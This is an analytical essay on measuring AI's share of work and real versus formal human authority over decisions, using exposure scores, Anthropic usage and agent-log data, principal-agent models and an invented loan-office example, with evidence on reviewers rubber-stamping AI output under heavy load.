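The 33% comes from a measure that Anthropic calls observed exposure. A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up and Claude's records show enough work-related use. Automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the government's forecast of job growth was 0.6 points lower, while β alone showed no such relationship. This supports the measure only slightly, because both numbers are estimates. The same report found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

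The half weight for collaborative use is a convention. If a worker spends half the day on a task that Claude automates and half on a task done with Claude's help, observed exposure is 75%. With a weight of one quarter, it would be 62.5%. Numbering autonomy levels raises the same difficulty, but here it affects only the collaborative part of the score.

Another approach is to ask workers what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic (2026) did this in a survey that it linked to the usage records of about 9,700 Claude users. Respondents' estimates were systematically higher than observed exposure. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and an understanding of context. The sample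 consists of regular Claude users, so it probably doesn't represent workers in general.

### Automation and augmentation

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and in a feedback loop, the user returns with corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an email. The other three count as augmentation. In these, the user works on a task with Claude over several rounds, learns something, or gets feedback on work already done.

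The table shows the split on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, using figures the company published in January (Anthropic, 2026). The shares don't quite add up to 100%.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Automation has not risen steadily over the series, and Anthropic suggests that new product features may explain part of the return to augmentation. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude use it differently. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation, but the share fell sharply in the February 2026 data. In the same edition as the fall, Anthropic (2026) noted that its coding agent, Claude Code, divides a job into smaller requests,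 which the index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall to such a change in classification. If so, the fall is weak evidence of how much work businesses delegate.

In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic focuses less on the overall split and more on how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, which it rates from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. These counts are more informative than the 0.37-point difference, which compares average ranks on a scale with no fixed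 unit.

Both the split and the rating describe what happens during a conversation, but the decision may come later. If the lender's system sent 1,000 files to Claude for recommendations, the index would count this as automation even if an officer later decided every case. It would count the work as augmentation if officers discussed each file with Claude, even if they then adopted every recommendation. The automation share is therefore a reasonable measure of how people hand over work, but it can misrank two offices by how much of the deciding is left to humans.

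### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues grade tasks on a Human Agency Scale by how much human involvement they need. At H1, the lowest level, an AI agent does the whole task alone. At H2 it performs best with a little human input. At H3 the human and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it needs a human continuously. A higher level isn't meant to be better, since different tasks suit different arrangements.

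Shao and colleagues applied the scale to O*NET tasks that people do on computers at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed workers in the relevant occupations. The workers described their jobs in a short audio interview, then rated only tasks they knew. The final data contain ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Separately, 52 AI experts rated which level was feasible with the technology of the time, and at least two experts rated each task.

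The workers' and experts' levels matched for only 26.9% of tasks. For another 47.5%, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts placed 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

The workers' ratings may not measure what workers want. Shao and colleagues call them desired levels, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would gladly hand over a task but doubts that AI can do it should answer H4 or H5. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore come from different beliefs about what AI can do. A separate question asked workers what they wanted, and they leaned toward full automation for 46.1% of tasks.

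The experts' ratings have limits too. Agreement among the experts was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings of feasibility also become outdated quickly. For example, mathematicians were one of only two occupations that the experts placed mostly at H5, but Anthropic has since announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote over 11 days, working largely on its own.

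Neither set of ratings describes who does the work now, and the scale would be hard to use for that purpose. To place the loan office at H3, for example, a grader would need evidence that the officer and the software together make better decisions than either alone. The officer's 50 reversals don't provide that evidence, because the lender doesn't yet know which borrowers will repay.

### Prediction and judgment

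Task lists treat making a decision as one item among many, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, divide the decision into prediction and judgment. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Prediction means estimating which state will occur, and they interpret recent progress in AI as better prediction. Judgment means working out what the payoff would be in each state, which takes effort.

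For a lender, denying a loan is the safe action and approving it is the risky one. Suppose the lender values a repaid loan at $1,000, a default at −$9,000 and a denial at zero. If p is the probability of repayment, approval is worthwhile when 1,000p is more than 9,000(1 − p), or when p is above 90%. If the lender values a default at −$4,000 instead, the cutoff drops to 80%. With the same prediction of an 85% chance of repayment, the lender would deny the applicant under the first valuation and approve them under the second.

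AI could make every prediction in the loan office and leave the judgment to people, who might exercise it only once, when a manager sets the cutoff. Software can then apply that cutoff to all 1,000 files without anyone weighing the payoffs for a particular applicant. A task share that covers only the work on each file would omit the manager's choice, although that choice affects every applicant near the cutoff. Agrawal and colleagues find that in complex environments, with many possible states, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends a great deal on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible.

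O*NET draws a similar line between two occupations. In the tasks Shao and colleagues quote, credit analysts analyze credit data to determine the risk of a loan, while financial managers approve or reject loans. If the first task were completely automated, the second would still be listed as human work, even if the managers approved every loan with a low risk rating.

An override can come from either part of the decision, and a count of overrides doesn't show which. When the loan officer approves one of the 40 applicants whom the software recommended denying, the officer may think the applicant is more likely to repay than the software predicts, or may accept the prediction and consider the loan worth the risk.

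### Chains of steps

Exposure scores rate each task in isolation. Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps and show that whether AI does a step can depend on the steps around it.

In this model, a person does a *manual* step without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and its output goes straight into another AI step without a human check. A *chain* is a run of AI steps with a human check only at the end.

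The model counts only human time. If one attempt takes a person t minutes to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds with probability q, the person needs 1/q attempts on average, so an augmented step takes an average of t/q minutes. For a chain, the expected time is t for the last step divided by the product of the success probabilities of all the steps. The table gives an example from the paper, with the expected time for augmenting each step worked out in the last column.

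| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Cost if augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Considered separately, the first two steps are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. Having the AI do all three in a chain costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The firm therefore does best to give the AI the middle step too, even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time and the step by itself is cheaper by hand. Doing that step by hand would break the chain, and the firm would lose the large saving on step 1.

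The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28. If the steps it does well are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the cost falls to 24.2. Half of the steps are exposed to AI in both workflows, but AI performs 0% of the steps in the first and 50% in the second.

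Demirer and colleagues found signs of such clustering in real work. In Anthropic's usage data, runs of consecutive AI tasks within an occupation averaged 1.45 tasks, noticeably longer than when they shuffled the tasks at random. O*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it. Runs were also longer than expected by chance in a second dataset, where practitioners had recorded the order themselves, though they averaged only 1.16 steps. Long chains were rare in these data, which include usage figures first published in 2025.

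The theory assumes that the person at the end of the chain recognizes every failed attempt, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that the main result still holds if each added step makes the check slightly longer. Missed errors are a bigger problem for a lender. If the software misreads an applicant's income in an early step, the summary at the end may still look reasonable. The officer would have to go back to the documents to find the mistake, which would use up much of the time the chain had saved.

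### The loan office's task share

To calculate a task share for the loan office, we need a list of steps and how long each one took before the AI was introduced. The times listed below are invented, like the rest of the example, and add up to the officer's original 30 minutes.

| Step | Minutes before the AI | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the application is complete | 2 | AI |
| 2. Choose and request further documents | 3 | AI |
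| 3. Check identity and look for signs of fraud | 4 | AI |
| 4. Work out the applicant's income | 7 | AI |
| 5. Compare debts with income | 5 | AI |
| 6. Summarize the file | 6 | AI |
| 7. Decide whether to approve | 2 | Officer |
| 8. Sign and send the letter | 1 | Officer |

The AI does six of the eight steps, or 75%. Those six steps used to take a person 27 of the 30 minutes, so the AI's share weighted by time is 90%.

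The weighted figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how finely the list divides the work. If the lender combined steps 1 to 6 into one step called "prepare the file", the AI would do one step of three, or 33%, but its share by time would still be 90%. This also matters when several AI agents divide a job among themselves.

The weights should come from the time people spent on each step before the AI was introduced, not the time the AI takes. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. AI therefore accounted for 86% of all hours worked, but it did not necessarily do 86% of what people would otherwise have done. An agent might take a minute or an hour to do steps 1 to 6, which take a person 27 minutes.

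The AI's share also depends on how human checks are counted. Suppose the officer checks the summary in step 6 but nothing before it. In Demirer and colleagues' terms, steps 1 to 5 are automated (21 minutes) and step 6 is augmented (6 minutes). If augmented work gets half weight, as in observed exposure, the AI's share is (21 + 3) / 30 = 80%. A lender could argue that the officer's signature makes all six steps augmented, which would reduce the share to 45%. Anyone who publishes such a figure should also publish the steps and weights behind it.

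The software's recommendation is missing from the list. Before the AI was introduced, the officer made the decision without one, so the recommendation has no baseline time and adds nothing to the AI's share, even though it changes the officer's verdict on 150 files.

### When a small task holds the discretion

Deciding takes only 2 of the 30 minutes, but it determines whether the applicant gets the loan. A lender could object that the AI has taken over 90% of the work but none of the discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between reasonable alternatives that lead to different outcomes.

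The objection is partly right, because the time a task takes is a poor measure of how much discretion it requires. Anthropic illustrates this by removing from each occupation the tasks that Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning but keep ticket purchases and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations. Two occupations with the same task share could therefore be left with work that requires very different amounts of judgment.

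But the discretion may come before the last step. Suppose the lender's rule is that debt payments may not exceed 40% of income. An applicant pays $1,800 a month on debts, earns a salary of $4,000 and makes about $1,000 from irregular freelance work. If step 4 counts the freelance income, the ratio is 36% and the applicant passes. If it doesn't, the ratio is 45% and the applicant fails. Both treatments are defensible, so an officer who applies the rule to the ratio on the screen only confirms a choice the software made three steps earlier.

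A lender can check its own list by asking, for each step, whether a competent person could reasonably have done it differently and whether that could have changed the outcome. Signing and sending the letter leaves no such choice, and comparing debts with income is mostly arithmetic. Requesting documents, looking for fraud, working out income and summarizing the file all leave some room for choice, and the AI now does all four. The officer's decision also leaves room for choice, as the 50 reversals show. The officer and the AI therefore share the discretion, so the lender's objection fails for this office, though it could succeed in one where the software only copied figures from forms.

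A task share can also weight steps by their importance to the job, as one of Anthropic's measures does. If the lender treats the decision as equal in importance to the other seven steps combined, and weights those seven by time, the AI's share falls from 90% to 48%. But the lender can't tell from the time records whether that weight is right. The records would also be the same whether the officer spent the two minutes of step 7 considering the case or copying the software's answer.

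## Who decides when a human signs: formal and real authority

The loan officer signs every file, but a signature shows only who had the right to decide. Economists call that right *formal authority*. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled how one person can hold the right to decide while another controls the decision. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board of directors, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose. In their model, this happens because a boss who knows much less than a subordinate usually does best to accept the subordinate's proposal.

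### The model

A principal (the boss) holds the right to decide, and an agent (the subordinate, not necessarily an AI) looks for a project to propose. The projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. Each party then tries to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Learning is all or nothing, which leaves three possible results:

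| Who is informed | What happens | Probability | If E = 0.6 and e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | She picks the project she likes best | E | 60% |
| Only the agent | She accepts his proposal | (1 − E)e | 36% |
| Neither | No project goes ahead | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 4% |

The agent holds real authority in the second row, so (1 − E)e measures how often a subordinate decides in practice. Accepting is the uninformed principal's best choice because the agent's favorite project earns her αB on average, which is more than nothing. Here B is what her own favorite project would earn her, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well their interests match. The principal's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the disutility of the effort she puts into learning.

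An informed principal keeps real authority even when her choice matches the agent's proposal. We therefore can't tell who controlled the 950 loan decisions just from the fact that they match the software's recommendations.

The model needs one change to fit the loan office, where the officer is the principal and the software is the agent. In the model, an uninformed agent admits ignorance and proposes nothing, but the loan software makes a recommendation on every file. An officer who accepts the recommendation whenever uninformed will follow the software on a share 1 − E of the files, or 40% with the numbers in the table. On 4% of all files, the officer would be following a recommendation with no useful information behind it.

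### More cases, less control

In an eight-hour day, the officer could read 16 files at 30 minutes each and now clears 160 at 3 minutes each. Aghion and Tirole treat this kind of overload by giving the principal m separate decisions to supervise. Her cost depends on the total attention she pays, mE, and she chooses E so that

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

The left side is her gain from being informed on one case, since she gets B instead of αeB. The right side is the added burden of a little more attention, which rises with the total attention she already gives. If m goes up and E stays the same, the added burden exceeds the gain, so she cuts E.

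How far E falls depends on how quickly the cost rises. Suppose the cost rises in proportion to total attention, and the officer is informed about 80% of the files, or about 13, when reviewing 16 recommendations a day. At 160 a day, the officer is still informed about 13 files, which is now 8%. If e is 0.9, the software's real authority, (1 − E)e, rises from 18% to 83%, while the officer's formal authority stays at 100%.

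The actual drop could be smaller, because software can also make checking easier, which raises E in the model. For example, a summary that links each income figure to the bank statement it came from lets the officer verify the figure in seconds, whereas a bare risk score gives the officer nothing to verify.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, expresses the same constraint as the ratio of available reviewer time to the time needed to review every item properly. If a proper review still takes 30 minutes, the loan office has 480 minutes for 4,800 minutes of work, a ratio of 10%. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

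The best recent evidence on AI output comes from a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. This is close to what the model predicts when attention is fixed, although a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

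The same study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues caution that these indicators miss many defects. Stable quality also would not show that humans kept control, since automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end and may have caught the errors instead.

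Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in overloading the boss, because subordinates who are rarely overruled have more reason to look for good projects. Loan software does the same work however often it is overruled, so an overloaded loan officer loses control without gaining this benefit.

### Giving the decision to the human or the AI

An organization can also choose who holds the formal right. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to this choice. The AI finds the organization's best option with probability q, at no extra cost. An employee, whose interests differ somewhat from the organization's, learns what the options are worth with probability h, which depends on effort. Whoever holds the right chooses if informed and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. The organization's expected payoff is then:

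- qB + (1 − q)hαB if the AI decides
- hαB + (1 − h)qB if the employee decides

The employee works less hard when the AI holds the right to decide, because the employee's findings matter only when the AI fails. Even an employee who keeps that right has less reason to work if the AI offers an acceptable fallback. The table uses a simple cost function from the paper, with α = 0.9. It assumes that the AI's choice gives the employee half the benefit of the employee's own choice. Payoffs are shares of B.

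| AI's success rate (q) | h if AI decides | Payoff | h if employee decides | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 100% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 | 70% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 55% | 0.90 |

With the weaker AI, the organization should leave the decision to the employee, and would do even better with no AI. With the stronger AI, the organization gains slightly by letting the AI decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may sometimes want an AI less reliable than the best available, or even one biased against the employee's interests, to keep the employee alert. The employee's column matters most for measurement, because h falls from 100% to 55% even though the employee holds the formal right to decide throughout.

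These figures assume that effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI, and experiments disagree about whether it does. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports a newer experiment on fact-checking, also found that confident AI predictions reduced effort, but the effect was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information. Participants tended to give the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they trusted their own judgment too much, so a drop in effort doesn't necessarily mean that people are deferring to the AI.

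### What would have to be observed to estimate E

Ordinary business records don't contain E, the chance that a reviewer knows enough about a case to make an independent choice. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the boss overrules subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. But a boss overrules a subordinate only when the boss is informed and disagrees. If the software has useful information on every file, the override rate equals E times the share of files on which an informed officer would disagree. The office's 5% rate could therefore come from an officer who is informed about every file and disagrees with 5% of the recommendations, or from one who is informed about a quarter of the files and disagrees with 20% of the recommendations on those files.

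The officer's first verdicts differ from the software's on 20% of files, which seems to favor the second account, but some of those verdicts may be mistakes that the officer corrected after a proper second look. The switch fraction, 150 of 200 here, includes both those corrections and the cases where the officer simply gave in to the software.

Edits are ambiguous in the same way. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a clinician may change little in an AI's draft because the draft is accurate or because they did not read it closely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of the AI's words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in drafts and writing habits could explain much of that range, but the spread is still a reason to estimate E for each reviewer separately.

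A better method is to give the reviewer recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. In a small example from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted notes described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. One error and six physicians are far too few for an estimate, but a lender could mix a few hundred test files with known errors into the officer's normal work. The catch rate would apply only to the kinds of errors tested, so the files should include subtle ones, such as income counted twice by the software.

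The lender could also question the officer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. The auditors grade what those people understood when they approved the work, so they have to hold the interview soon after announcing it, before anyone can catch up. If people don't understand 25% of the work they approved, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if they don't understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

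Finding one failure is easier than estimating a rate. If the officer could explain 60 of 100 randomly chosen files, E would be roughly 50% to 70%. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people check more carefully, which is good for the lender but makes the estimate too high for an office without audits.

### Review time as evidence

Time per case is much easier to collect, and very short times can be strong evidence. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna reviewed certain claims. An algorithm compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, according to former employees. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and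 spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, they spent about 100 hours on all of those denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to elaborate. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were only rubber-stamping the software's output, they would struggle to comply with state law.

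If the former employees' account is right, E was practically zero. The doctors had formal authority, but the list had determined the result before they signed. A team led by a physician had written that list, so the reviewing doctors had lost much of their real authority to the people who chose which treatments to match with each diagnosis. A low E shows that the reviewer doesn't decide. Finding out whether another human does requires a separate examination of the rules behind the software.

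Decision times longer than a second or two are harder to interpret. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), an experiment on classifying short segments of sleep recordings, technologists took about 2.3 seconds per segment when a human scorer's recommendation was correct and 2.9 seconds when it was wrong. The extra time suggests that they often noticed a problem even though they worked fast. For an expert with a narrow task, the difference in time between good and bad recommendations is more informative than the average time.

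Reviewers may also deliberately spend more time on some files than others, which an average doesn't show. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who use warning signs to choose which outputs to check closely, and who become more selective as the queue grows. The loan officer could spend 1 minute on each of 150 files and 33 minutes on each of the other 10, and the average would still be 3 minutes. This may catch more errors than spending 3 minutes on every file, if the officer picks the right 10, but the software mostly decides for the other 150 applicants.

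A slow review doesn't prove control either. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to completion, but much of that time may have been spent waiting. Even an officer who studies a file for the full 30 minutes may have no practical way to reject the recommendation. In the model, an informed principal always gets her way, but a real reviewer may need a manager's permission to reject a recommendation, or may risk missing a target by doing so. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) therefore counts an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, request further checks and override the recommendation in practice.

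A person who follows advice may still be making the decision. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that an algorithm's risk score helped most with complex referrals. The score may have condensed a long family history and left workers free to think about the harder parts of the case, or it may just have drawn their attention to that history. Judges also seem not to rely heavily on risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, found no evidence that judges use the scores as a shortcut, and cites a study in which the influence of automated recommendations declined over time.

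Aghion and Tirole also describe a boss who knows she would prefer another option but accepts a subordinate's choice on a minor matter, so that she can save her interventions for important ones. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is giving up. A loan officer might likewise read a file and accept a slightly cautious denial of a small loan. The records would show the same quick signature as for a file the officer never opened.

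## What records of agent use can count

An AI agent's log records much more than a signature does. It normally contains every instruction from a person, every action the agent took, every approval or refusal, and the time of each event. A company can compute measures from such logs for hundreds of thousands of sessions without asking users how they work. But the logs only list events, so someone still has to infer who decided what.

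Suppose the loan software works as an agent, and the officer uses it on the applicant who makes about $1,000 a month from irregular freelance work. The officer tells the agent to prepare the file and lets it act without asking for permission. It takes 12 actions in 4 minutes, such as opening bank statements and adding up income. The officer then interrupts and tells it to leave out the freelance income. The agent takes 6 more actions in 2 minutes and finishes by recommending that the officer deny the loan. The table gives five measures from the log of this work. A *turn* is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a person.

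| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turn | The longer of 4 and 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Actions per instruction | 18 ÷ 2 | 9 |
| Actions approved automatically | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Turns interrupted | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Files finished without intervention | 0 of 1 | 0% |

A reader could infer from the automatic approvals that the agent acted on its own, or from the last row that it needed the officer. None of the five measures shows that the officer decided the case with one sentence. Leaving out the freelance income pushed the applicant over the lender's limit on debt payments.

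### The autonomy coefficient

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, turn the share of work finished without intervention into a formal measure:

α = decisions the AI makes alone / all decisions

They want to expose products that companies sell as AI although hidden workers do most of the work. In their view, an α below 0.5 identifies such a product, while a sound one scores above 0.8 in steady use. Their only evidence is one case study, in which an existing product scored 0.38 and people accounted for over 90% of the cost of its decisions. Its successor's score rose from 0.45 to 0.85 over three rounds of re-engineering.

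The 0.38 and the 0.85 come from different calculations, so the rise from one to the other doesn't show how much less of the work people did. The 0.38 is for a product in use, where α is the share of decisions in which the company takes the AI's output without human intervention. The 0.85 is for a product in testing, where a human and the AI decide the same cases separately and α is the share on which they agree. In an earlier stage of testing, α is the share of cases on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises α.

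At the loan office, α is 0 if signing a file counts as intervention and 0.95 if only a reversal does. In the agreement test, α is 0.8 because the officer's first verdict matches the AI's recommendation on 800 of 1,000 files. Software with no permission to decide anything could also score 0.8, so agreement is a poor measure of autonomy.

α also doesn't track the amount of human work. Suppose the software decided 800 files alone, and the officer checked a tenth of those for 3 minutes each and decided the other 200 from scratch in 30 minutes each. α would be 0.8, and the human time would be 4 + 100 = 104 hours. The actual office, where the officer signs everything, needs only 50 hours. The first arrangement is far more automated as measured by α, although it takes more than twice as much human time. Its higher α does reflect the fact that no person would ever look at 720 of the applicants.

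### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy applied several of these measures to its coding agent, Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile for the length of a turn, or stretch of work, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes, so only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. The median turn took about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Turn length is therefore good evidence that some people hand over much longer jobs than before, but weak evidence about the typical user. This measure also falls when subagents work on parts of a job at the same time.

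Anthropic's data on its own employees allow a more useful comparison because they also cover whether the work succeeded. Between August and December, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success suggests that interventions didn't fall only because people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the rise in success is less certain than the fall in interventions.

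People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Automatic approval and interruptions can both become more common because approving actions and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise the same work. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, so a user who keeps that setting can refuse a bad action in advance and seldom has to interrupt. A user who has approved everything beforehand can only step in while the agent is working. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If automatic approval grows from 20%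 to 40% of sessions, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) to 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%). Anthropic's data also showed a rise, but in this example nobody has changed how closely they watch under either setting.

The 1% and 21% are invented, and a gap that large may be unrealistic, so other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have better instincts for when to step in, and that they may take on harder tasks. The data cover accounts created after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may also have preferred automatic approval from the start.

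People interrupt agents for many reasons, only some of which involve a disagreement about what to do. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had received enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a human decision would overstate how often people correct the agent's judgment.

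An agent can also hand a decision back to the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches. The user does make the choice in these cases, which looks like human control in the log, but the agent has already drawn up the options.

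For agents that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic can analyze only individual tool calls, single requests to use a tool such as a search engine or a file editor. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Involvement may drop because approving every step is less practical when there are many. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more independence.

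Claude made these classifications too. In manual checks it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, such as when the agent was only moderating a person's message. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds, but they are upper bounds only on involvement that is visible in the log. If the loan software sent each file to Claude and the officer then decided in a separate program, Anthropic's data would not include the officer's decision. Because Claude overcounts involvement and the log can miss some of it, the true shares could be higher or lower than 87% and 67%.

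### Who makes each decision

Counts of approvals and interruptions don't identify any particular decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier, which is a language model following fixed instructions, reads each session and lists all the meaningful decisions in it. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run) and assigns each one to the user or to Claude. This gives the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

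On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led Claude to take around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This pattern gives the classifier some support, because the action counts come from the structure of the session rather than from a model's classification of who decided.

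The number of actions still can't replace the classifier, because a longer run of actions doesn't necessarily mean that the person decides less. Each prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Claude rated users' expertise on a five-point scale from how they framed requests, what they asked it to check and who corrected whom. An expert may be able to hand over more work at once because the instruction already settles more of the open questions. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over all four steps, so a good part of the raw difference has other causes.

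The classifier gives every decision equal weight. Suppose a lender's programmer uses Claude Code to build loan software, and Claude chooses both the name of a file and how the software treats an applicant with a missing bank statement. Each counts as one execution decision, although only the second could change who gets a loan. Planning decisions are also weighted equally, so if the user makes seven out of ten, the other three might still include the choice of method that everything else depends on.

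Equal weighting also makes the totals depend on how finely the classifier divides the work, as in an unweighted count of the loan office's steps. Anthropic reports planning and execution separately, which keeps many small execution decisions from outweighing the planning decisions. Within each category, though, the share can still change if the classifier splits some decisions more finely than others. Because each decision has a single owner, the shares also can't show that one party proposed an option and the other selected it, which *Atria Dawn* did show for research projects.

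The classifier's accuracy is hard to establish. Anthropic compared the classifier's labels for the type of work with automatic records, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. That is a good check on those labels, but it doesn't test the labels for who made the decisions. The classifiers also agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, though two models can share a bias. Human labels would be the natural standard, but Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. A transcript also can't show whether a user who silently accepted Claude's plan had read it.

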